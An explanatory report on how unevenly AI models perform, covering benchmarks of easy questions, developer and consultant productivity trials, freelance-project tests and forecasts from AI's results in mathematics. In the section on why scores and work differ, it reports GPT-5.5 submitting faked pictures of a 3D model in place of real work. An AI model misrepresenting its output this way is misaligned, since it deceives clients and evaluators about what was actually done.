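Morris and colleagues of Google DeepMind illustrate the index with two Google models. The maths test is a 15-question American competition, and the visual reasoning test consists of puzzles with coloured grids.

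| | Maths score | Maths z | Visual score | Visual z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 0 | 64.2% | 0 | |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | | 22.8 points | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z values. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that is (1.99 + 1.02)/2, or 1.50, and for Gemini 3 Pro it is (2.29 − 0.47)/2, or 0.91. The newer model is better at both tasks, and it is less uneven because it improved much more at visual reasoning.

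Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and two tasks are far too few to describe a model. The human scores also come from different groups, with students good enough to enter the competition for maths and people in general for the visual task. If the maths comparison also used the general population, both models would probably reach the limit of 3, which would make the index 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro. The index would still fall from the older model to the newer one, but both models would look more uneven.

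Both tests also have a maximum score. A perfect maths score gives a z of 2.50, so Gemini 3 Pro's maths score had almost no room left to rise, while its visual reasoning score had plenty. A model with perfect scores on both would have a J of 0.47. Any model close to the maths maximum will therefore look smoother on this measure as its visual reasoning score approaches perfection, even if its mathematical ability is growing faster than ever.

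A useful index would need many tasks, and Morris and colleagues suggest choosing them from theories of human mental abilities, from practical skills such as writing and coding, or from what people actually use AI for. The same model could get a different result under each choice. They also propose comparing a model's measured abilities with the abilities users think it has, which would show directly where people expect too much or too little.

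### Very easy questions

The best current evidence on simple tasks comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in November. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of expert-level questions. The new benchmark has 544 questions that most people can answer, grouped into 136 families of four closely related ones. One question shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

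Most benchmarks report how often a model answers a question correctly on a single try. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best of 18 models scored between 96% and 98% by that measure. They passed every family of questions when one success in four tries was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer all the questions in a family correctly every time. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4% on this stricter measure. Some smaller models did far worse, and one scored 18.6%.

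Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four unrelated questions all right only 89% of the time. The drop still matters, because anyone who relies on a model for routine work needs it to be right every time, and a single correct answer does not show that it will be.

Visual mistakes made up 73% of wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that these included mistakes about position, direction or a path in an image (31% of wrong answers) and mistakes in counting objects (23%). Images appear in 316 of the 544 questions (58%), so a large share of visual mistakes was likely anyway, but models still seem to perform worse on images than on text. Giving them more time to reason also helped much less with images than with text.

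Kelly and colleagues selected questions that were likely to cause failures, so models would make fewer mistakes on a typical set of easy questions than these figures suggest. They based the types of question on widely shared social media posts about embarrassing AI mistakes. They kept a new question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if a failure would seem absurd for such a capable system.

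The best models answer even selected questions, such as ones about counting mugs, correctly at least 96% of the time. "Usually right, but not reliably" therefore describes them much more accurately than "cannot count", which someone might conclude from a post about a model miscounting mugs.

### How training can make a model uneven

Researchers seldom know exactly what data a large model learned from, which makes it hard to explain a particular failure. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a small language model from scratch on a single task, the 15 puzzle. The player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order.

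Bhatia invented a tiny language for the puzzle. Each "sentence" lists the tiles of a starting board, then the moves that solve it, and ends with a full stop. A conventional program solved a million random boards, and Bhatia trained the model to predict the next symbol in these solutions, as ordinary language models learn to predict the next word.

Of 3,000 new random boards, the model solved 2,996 with exactly the same moves as the conventional program and two more with different moves. It could not have memorised the answers, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards.

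Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from solved. It made several wrong moves and then tried an impossible one. It also failed when the board was already solved and it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so its confidence didn't indicate that they were wrong.

The cause was the training data. Random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of being solved, so a million random boards would probably include none. The solutions did pass through nearly solved boards, but almost always at the end of a long list of moves rather than as a starting position. The model had learned to continue such lists, which works almost perfectly on scrambled boards but fails on easy ones.

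A person who can solve a scrambled board can also solve one that needs a single move, because every solution ends with such a move. This inference from hard boards to easy ones is so safe for people that few would think to check it. But it fails for the model, whose errors are on the boards people find easiest.

Bhatia's example shows that a model's abilities can be uneven because some tasks are rare in its training data, without any fault in its design. This supports Mineault and colleagues' suggestion that progress is fastest where data are plentiful. The rare tasks may include very easy ones, which people have little reason to write down. Large models learn from far more varied data, and the example does not show that all their failures have this cause. Adding easy boards to the training data would probably fix the small model, just as developers can fix known weaknesses in large ones.

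### Whether unevenness is shrinking

Models are failing at easy tasks less often. When SimpleBench launched, people without special knowledge beat every model on its more than 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions. A small sample of nine people averaged 83.7%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable came close with 81.9%. The benchmark's website has since crossed out the statement that people outperform every model.

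Humanity's First Exam suggests the same. Its creators chose the questions in May and June 2026 because models at the time sometimes failed them, and by November the best models were getting nearly all of them right on a single try. (Because one failure by one of the five models was enough for a question to qualify, some models could probably answer most of them already.)

Krakauer reports apparent evidence that models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variation fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. Krakauer suggests that newer reasoning models do especially well on tasks that need long chains of reasoning, while others do better at recalling facts.

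The 64% figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer accepts that this is too few to confirm the change. Four models' scores will always produce a fairly large first component, because they can differ from their average in at most three independent ways. The correlations can also fall when a benchmark becomes too easy, because once every model scores close to 100%, the remaining differences are mostly chance. Zhu's first component still accounted for 79.4% of the variation in July 2026, with many more models and newer benchmarks, so the general factor remains.

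Models' abilities can become more uneven relative to people's even if the general factor stays stable. Their weakest abilities are catching up with people's, but their strongest have moved far beyond them, especially in mathematics. The jaggedness index would miss much of this, because it treats all scores more than three standard deviations above the human average as the same. So models are probably failing on fewer easy tasks, but the gap between their best and worst abilities may well be growing.

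Rarer failures are also harder for users to discover. If a model is right 97% of the time, someone who tries it on 20 unrelated questions has a 54% chance of seeing no mistakes.

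## Programming and office work: test scores against results

A benchmark score measures how often a model gets a task right. Employers also want to know whether a model will help their staff work faster or better, and one that scores well may do neither. Programming is a good place to check this, because models were scoring well on coding tests by 2025.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

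*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run between February and June 2025 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, on large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. For each task, the researchers decided at random, with equal odds, whether the developer could use AI. Developers who were allowed to use AI could choose not to, but when they used it, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

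Everyone expected AI to save time. The table converts the forecasts and the result to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

AI made the developers about 19% slower, but afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. With so few developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but every forecast was far outside that range.

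The experts had some reason to be optimistic. In one earlier experiment, AI cut the time programmers needed to write a very simple web server by 56%. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) tested 96 Google engineers on a more complex task and found that AI cut the time by about 21%. Experts who relied on results like these were generalizing from tasks that anyone could start fresh to old, complicated projects that the developers knew extremely well.

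That cannot explain why the developers were still wrong after doing the work themselves. They were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longest, since their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, with or without AI. But they misjudged how much difference AI made. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel faster.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code it wrote. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, where they needed the least help.

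Becker and colleagues asked readers not to overgeneralize from the slowdown, because AI might save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. One participant warned in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake.

### Why the 2025 figure is out of date

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In the raw results (METR, 2026), the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both estimates are in the opposite direction from the original trial's, but both confidence intervals include no effect.

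METR considers these figures unreliable because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the reluctance worse.

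If developers leave out of a trial some of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving can be much smaller than the real one. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't change the time for the other six. AI then cuts the total from 100 hours to 80, a saving of 20%. If the developer leaves out three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining seven take 65 hours instead of 70, and the measured saving is about 7%.

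*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) finds an overall speed-up of 6% in METR's data, with effects between 5% and 25% depending on the tasks and developers. Adjusting for missing tasks and developers, using assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, gives a speed-up of 20%. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. Using the 19% slowdown to describe today's far stronger tools is therefore overgeneralizing from a failure.

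Surveys give much higher figures. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). When METR asked how much more *valuable* their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public output from only two, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

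Gains in speed and value differ partly because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR (2026) distinguishes between the speed-up on the tasks people did before AI, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work. Suppose a researcher used to spend eight hours a day on analysis. With AI, the same analysis takes seven hours, and the researcher spends the last hour making an interactive chart that would have taken nine hours by hand and is worth a fifth of a day's analysis. The researcher could honestly report any of three figures as the benefit of AI: the old work goes 1.14 times as fast (8/7), the new day's work would have taken 2.1 times as long without AI (17/8), and the day's work is worth 1.2 times as much.

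Counting code has a similar weakness. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents must have at least doubled what an Anthropic researcher achieves if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

### Consultants with GPT-4

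AI can also change whether people get the right answer. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that tested this with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

About half the consultants had to invent a new shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. The 18 steps included brainstorming, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps and worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their answers over 30% higher. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that the half who had done worse on a preliminary task gained more from AI (31%) than the half who had done better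 (11%).

The other consultants had to advise a company's chief executive on which of its brands had the most potential. The right answer depended on details in the interview notes, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. Consultants given GPT-4 didn't have to use it or accept its answers. Without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given GPT-4 and the introduction. The two AI groups together did about 19 percentage points worse than the group without AI.

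A manager reading the recommendations would have had trouble spotting the bad ones. Graders who did not know the right answer rated each recommendation from 1 to 10 on how coherent and persuasive it was. Right answers written without AI averaged about 6, while wrong answers written with AI averaged, by the paper's estimates, about 7.

The experiment shows that experienced people can fail to notice when a task is unsuitable for AI, even when it resembles their daily work and is about as complex as tasks where AI helps. The short introduction to prompts did not solve this and may have made it worse. The 19-point loss does not show how often AI misleads consultants, because the researchers designed the brand case so that GPT-4 would fail if someone simply pasted it in. The case is also only one task, which current models might well solve.

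Even the researchers and senior consultants who designed the tasks could not predict which ones GPT-4 would do well, so they had to test the tasks on it and revise them several times. Choosing tasks for AI by how hard they seem, or by how well it did the previous task, is therefore unreliable. Dell'Acqua and colleagues advise organisations to evaluate each task in a workflow separately.

### Whole projects

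Consultants using GPT-4 could correct its mistakes, but *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents working without help. It used 240 freelance projects in fields including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. Each came with the client's instructions, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. The projects had taken people a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's.

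In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports the results that the Center for AI Safety, a co-creator of the index, published in July 2026. The November figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date | AI system | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
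| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better models are not the only reason for the rise. By July, the agents worked in pairs, with one acting as a demanding client who opened the files, compared them with the instructions and sent the work back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, three times the limit for the other models. (It attempted only 218 of the projects, because US export controls interrupted the test. If it had failed all the rest, its score would have been 14.6%.)

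Models did much better on other tests over the same period. In October 2025, when no agent completed more than 2.5% of the freelance projects, models were already close to human professionals on GDPval, a set of shorter tasks from many occupations. In late 2026, Opus 5.5 completed about 21% of the projects but passed 85% of the tasks in a coding test run by Amazon, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

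Someone who inferred from GDPval in 2025 that AI could do most freelance work unaided would have been badly wrong. Part of the difference between the two results comes from the kind of work tested. The index includes a lot of design, video and audio work, and it leaves out some kinds of programming because evaluators could not easily judge them, so the 2.5% did not estimate how much programming AI could do. It also didn't justify much confidence about future results, since the best score rose more than sixteenfold in just over a year.

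### Why scores and work differ

The most common problem with the agents' work in 2025 was poor quality, which affected 45.6% of what they delivered. Some work had more than one fault, with 35.7% incomplete and 17.6% including corrupted files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Faults like these are obvious to a client, but a high score on another test would not have predicted them, for several reasons.

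Unlike an exam question, a real job often depends on information that nobody has written down. Developers in METR's study complained that AI did not know the unstated rules of their projects, which they had learned over an average of 1,500 contributions. A developer can write these rules down for the AI, but that takes time. The Remote Labor Index is easier than many jobs in this respect, because it excludes projects that require talking to a client or working in a team.

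Mistakes accumulate over the many steps of a long task, but length only partly explains which tasks are hard for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that tasks that take people longer are not generally harder for AI across the index, although they are in programming. The kind of work can matter more than the length. In 2025, agents could make a good interactive chart from data, but a simple drawing might look like a child's.

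Automatic tests don't check some of the standards that work has to meet. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write code that did the main thing a task required. But it typically left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules, so the project would not have accepted the code as it was. For the freelance projects, Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading with detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

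AI graders overestimated how often AI models succeeded. In July 2026, they put GPT-5.5's success rate at nearly three times the human evaluators' figure, and Opus 4.8's at about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and the only way to discover this was to open the model and look at its shape. An AI grader that cannot use the 3D software properly will miss such a fault for much the same reason that an AI worker commits it.

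Benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, which leaves out much of what programming and office work involve. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) add in *We tried to automate Epoch* that developers sometimes train models for a particular benchmark, much as a school coaches pupils for an exam.

**The cost of checking.** Suppose a person can do a task alone in h hours, and that instructing an AI and checking its work takes c hours. If the AI succeeds with probability p, and the person starts again from scratch when it fails, the expected time is

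c + (1 − p)h

If a person has to do a task themselves whenever the AI fails, using the AI saves time on average only if its success rate is higher than the time needed to explain and check the task divided by the time the person would take to do it alone. For a one-hour task that takes half an hour to explain and check, the AI has to succeed more than half the time. If it succeeds 44% of the time, the person will need an average of 64 minutes instead of 60. So an AI that gets many tasks right can still slow down someone who works quickly, like the developers in METR's study.

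On long projects, an AI can fail more often and still be worth trying, provided that its work is quick to check. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index took an average of 11.4 minutes to check a project, under 2% of the 11.5 hours that a typical project took to complete. At that speed, trying the AI first would save time even if it usually failed. But the evaluators could compare its work with a professional's finished version, and a client would not have one. The AI also costs money. An agent that spent its whole $150 budget would have to succeed 75% of the time to be worth trying on a $200 project, and 24% of the time on a project that cost $633, the average. Fable 5, which had that budget, succeeded 16.1% of the time.

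### Misjudging the time AI saves

Checking and explaining can take longer than doing the task if the task is simple enough. Yu, Cheng and colleagues studied this in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (May 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,691 people. The tasks all took less than five minutes, and some were as easy as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist.

One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and other people then did them:

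| | Without AI | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted well how long they would take by themselves, but they expected AI to halve the time. It saved only 7.5 seconds, which could be due to chance. On the easier tasks, people took 70.2 seconds with AI and 60.2 seconds without it. Writing the prompt took longer than reading the answer, even though 41% of prompts were just copies of the instructions.

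People can also overestimate how much time AI will save them on a task it can do. They rightly believe that a chatbot can add 27 and 56, but they seem to assume that because it answers instantly, they will finish sooner with it, and to forget the time they will spend typing. Participants expected much less from human help, predicting that another participant's assistance would save only about 11 seconds.

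Practice with AI made people worse at judging whether it would save them time. In the third experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to do two tasks either with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use AI for two easy tasks. Those who had used AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others. They were also less likely to agree that the easy tasks would be faster to do alone, although doing them alone was faster on average. Two tasks is very little practice, and people who use AI every day may learn in time. But METR's developers had spent dozens of hours with AI tools and still misjudged how long their work took.

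### What firms test before they buy

Firms that buy AI because of its general reputation have had mixed results. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* describes how the payments company Klarna announced that its chatbot could do the work of hundreds of customer-service agents, but later brought people back to improve the service. It also cites a 2026 report in which 54% of workers had avoided their employer's AI tools in the previous month and done tasks by hand, while another 33% had not used AI at all. These figures show that employees may not use the tools their employer buys, but they don't show whether the workers were wrong to avoid them.

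In the paper's mathematical model, workers divide their time between doing each project carefully and doing more projects. If they think the AI is better than it is, they spend too little time on each project. A more capable AI can then reduce the total amount of successful work, because workers cut their own effort by more than the improvement justifies. If they underestimate the AI, a better one still helps, but less than it could. Correcting workers' beliefs is therefore most useful when they expect too much. This theory explains how firms could lose from a better AI, but it doesn't provide evidence of how many do.

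Some organisations have tested AI on their own work. Google tested its own AI tools on a task typical of a large company, and the researchers warned that the 21% saving might not hold for other tools or later dates. The Boston Consulting Group ran its experiment with about 7% of its individual consultants and learned what no general benchmark would have shown, that GPT-4 was useful for planning a product launch but risky for a case like the one about brands.

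Epoch AI tested other companies' models on jobs its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and marked the results by the standards it applies to people. Hong and colleagues report that the best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the available points. Someone still has to find and supply what is missing, so this score doesn't mean the models did 65% of the jobs. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch AI's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

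A firm's own trial can also measure the time and expense that a headline score leaves out. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 came first on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, but took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. The model may be good value for checking legal documents overnight, but it is too slow to help someone with a customer on the phone.

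Firms usually try out software by letting some staff use it for a few weeks and then asking what they think. METR's trial suggests that staff could be confident but wrong, since its developers would have recommended a tool that was slowing them down. It is safer to time the work and have someone check its quality without knowing who used AI. The firm should also choose the tasks before anyone knows whether AI will be allowed, and make sure that staff don't hold back tasks they would rather not do by hand.

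There is little direct evidence that such trials lead to better decisions. To find out, researchers would have to compare firms that tested AI on their own tasks with similar firms that relied on benchmarks or reputation, and see which were happier with their choice a year later. The indirect evidence is encouraging. In one of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, after people saw an AI's separate results for easy and hard maths questions, most gave it only the questions it was better at.

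Trial results go out of date quickly. Before Epoch AI began its larger tests, its researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI to do parts of his job, and it failed at every task. Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. Models soon earned about two thirds of the points in the larger tests, though these used different tasks, so the scores are not directly comparable. A firm that had rejected AI after a trial like Ho's would have needed to repeat the trial within months.

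## Mathematics results and forecasts of general AI

Forecasts are a good way to check how people generalize, because they eventually turn out right or wrong. Some of the best-documented forecasts about AI and mathematics were far too low.

In August 2021, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley offered prizes for forecasting AI's scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then got 6.9% right. Professional forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025. Google announced a score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, so progress that was expected to take nearly four years took less than one. The organisers had also paid a team with a strong record to forecast the 2026 score, and the team gave about a 75% chance that the score would still be below 50.3%.

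The contest's forecasters underestimated progress on a set of multiple-choice exams (57% forecast, 68% actual) but overestimated how well programs would recognise pictures altered to fool them.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). Both groups put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below one in ten. In July 2025, two models scored high enough for gold by solving five of the six problems. Vatter notes in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs* that this score tied them for 27th place with 46 of the world's best school students, and that they failed the sixth problem, as did almost every human contestant.

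### Reading too much into failures

The forecasters may have inferred too much from AI's mistakes on simple tasks. A model that cannot add reliably looks hopeless at competition mathematics, as a person would be. A fairly modest gain in basic accuracy can turn a model's terrible score into a respectable one. If a problem takes ten steps and one mistake ruins the answer, a model that gets each step right 77% of the time solves about 7% of such problems, while one that does so 93% of the time solves about 48%.

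Models can also solve hard problems while still making simple mistakes. Vatter, who teaches mathematics at a university, found that ordinary consumer models could solve some problems that take people years of study to approach, yet often made basic errors in logic.

Nobody knows whether the forecasters reasoned from such mistakes, because the contest collected their probabilities but not their reasons. They may have just extended a trend. But researchers had tried few models and methods on MATH by 2021, so there was little trend to extend, and a careful forecaster should have assigned more probability to very high scores.

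Later forecasts were more accurate. In a survey of forecasts for 2025 scored by Epoch AI, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with checkable answers, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecasters were too optimistic about one programming test (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and too pessimistic about a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual).

Some forecasts of AI progress have been too high. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described AI going from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace it described. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. Someone who had concluded from the MATH contest that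 forecasts of AI are always too low would have wrongly expected progress to be even faster than *AI 2027* described.

### The results of 2026 and what people concluded

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, by showing that the equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Credit is disputed. *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026) recounts that Tristan Buckmaster had announced a closely related result with Levent Alpöge the day before OpenAI's announcement. In October, OpenAI published solutions to, or progress on, 372 more problems.

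These results surprised specialists too. Goldberg (2026), an Oxford professor, wrote in *Mathematics and AI* that she had not predicted them and did not believe AI could solve major problems until she saw it herself at the end of July. She calls the situation an "existential crisis" for mathematics because it may leave no room for the young people who would otherwise lead the field in twenty years. Her conclusion is about mathematics, but others drew conclusions about AI in general.

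One of them was the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had been sceptical of the companies' main training method, which rewards models for reaching results that a computer can check. In December 2025, Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that this approach was "doomed" if AI was really close to learning as people do. Less than a year later, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicted that AI would be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. The argument runs roughly as follows:

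1. AI is already speeding up research at the leading AI companies.
2. In mathematics, AI went from unreliable addition in 2023 to a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, by solving well-defined problems with checkable answers.
3. Much of AI research consists of similar problems, so AI will soon be excellent at it.
4. Better learning methods improve AI at many tasks at once, not just the task that researchers tested them on.
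5. Automated research will therefore fit as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single year, and AI will become better than people at everything.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He does not claim that a model that can solve Navier–Stokes can do other jobs. He generalizes from the method, as Herbert Simon did in the 1950s, and applies it to one other field, AI research. He expects that research to improve AI at everything else.

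This inference is more careful than "AI can do the hardest mathematics, so it can do my job", but it requires several premises to be true together. If each of the first four premises is 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four are true is about 41% (0.8⁴). The conclusion could still be true for other reasons.

### Why mathematics suited AI

Timothy Gowers pointed out in August that nearly all the most famous problems AI had solved by then involved finding an example or a counterexample. One was the Jacobian conjecture. According to *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, finding the counterexample among a vast number of possibilities was hard, but checking it was quick.

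Gowers doubts that AI has a special talent for counterexamples, since proving a theorem also involves a lot of searching for things that may exist, such as an intermediate property that links the assumptions to the conclusion. He suggests that AI has the broader strengths of knowing a huge amount of mathematics and being fast enough to make many failed attempts before it succeeds. It should therefore do best where the right method is to try many ideas, not necessarily new ones, until one works. He expected people to remain better, for the moment, at "conceptual" arguments that require digging deeper and deeper into a problem.

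Gowers's evidence was mainly how experts reacted. Many were amazed that AI had solved a problem, then looked at the solution and decided that a suitable specialist could have found it with the right small hint. Gowers said he had no scientific answer and expected his account to become outdated quickly. Wide knowledge and many attempts could still explain much of AI's success.

Making many attempts is useful only if someone can recognise a success. If each attempt has a probability q of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

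1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

When each attempt has a 1% chance of success (q = 1%), 300 attempts give a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. If one does, a computer that can check proofs will find it. Without a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, someone who picks an answer at random still has only a 1% chance of being right.

OpenAI's October results show how much failure is tolerable in mathematics. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. That success rate is a triumph in mathematics, where the failures wasted only computing time, but a program that paid invoices with the same success rate would be useless. The occasional failures on easy questions that Humanity's First Exam exposed are likewise more tolerable in mathematics than in paying invoices.

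Besides proving theorems, mathematicians think of theorems worth proving and explain them clearly, and AI is still bad at some of this work. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates a personal productivity gain of about 50% from using AI for mathematics, although AI often does in minutes what used to take hours. If AI did its share instantly, a 50% gain would mean that this share used to take one third of the working time, since 1/(1 − ⅓) = 1.5. So even within mathematics, the headline results are better evidence of AI's ability at one task than at the whole job.

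The philosopher Toby Ord raises a related objection to Patel's argument, that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or discover profound new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new concept can matter more to them than the answer to an old question. AI companies mainly want methods that work, even if nobody knows why.

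### How far AI research resembles mathematics

AI research has each of the features that helped AI in mathematics, but only in part.

| Feature | In mathematics | In AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers | A computer can check every step of a formal proof | Researchers can measure a model's score, but the score may not capture the ability they want |
| Cheap retries | A failed attempt costs only computing time | Small experiments are fairly cheap, but the largest training runs are not |
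| Written knowledge | Models can learn from almost all past mathematics | Much is in print, but companies keep some of their best methods secret |

**Checkable answers.** Researchers can easily measure a model's *loss*, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Patel suggests other measures, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. But the AI researcher Cindy Wu objects that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that a model cannot cheat on. Loss only partly answers her objection, because nobody has an equally simple measure of good video editing or sound business advice.

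Some methods show their full benefit only in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in small training runs and by a factor of 4 in runs 100,000 times larger. A researcher who tried it only on a small run might discard it. Davidson thinks this is a real obstacle to rapid AI self-improvement, but probably a small one, given how often companies are likely to measure their progress.

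Patel uses the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an example of how far known ideas can go. Researchers were already using its main ingredient, attention, before the 2017 paper that introduced it. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas. An AI that had read everything and never got tired might find many such combinations. However, it is much easier to see which ideas belong together after someone has combined them. In 2015, a researcher would have had to choose that combination from among many others that led nowhere.

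There is better evidence that improvements in learning methods help with many tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also works for images. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that many of the mathematical advances of early 2026 came from general-purpose models, such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, that had no special mathematical training. AlphaGo, by contrast, could only play Go.

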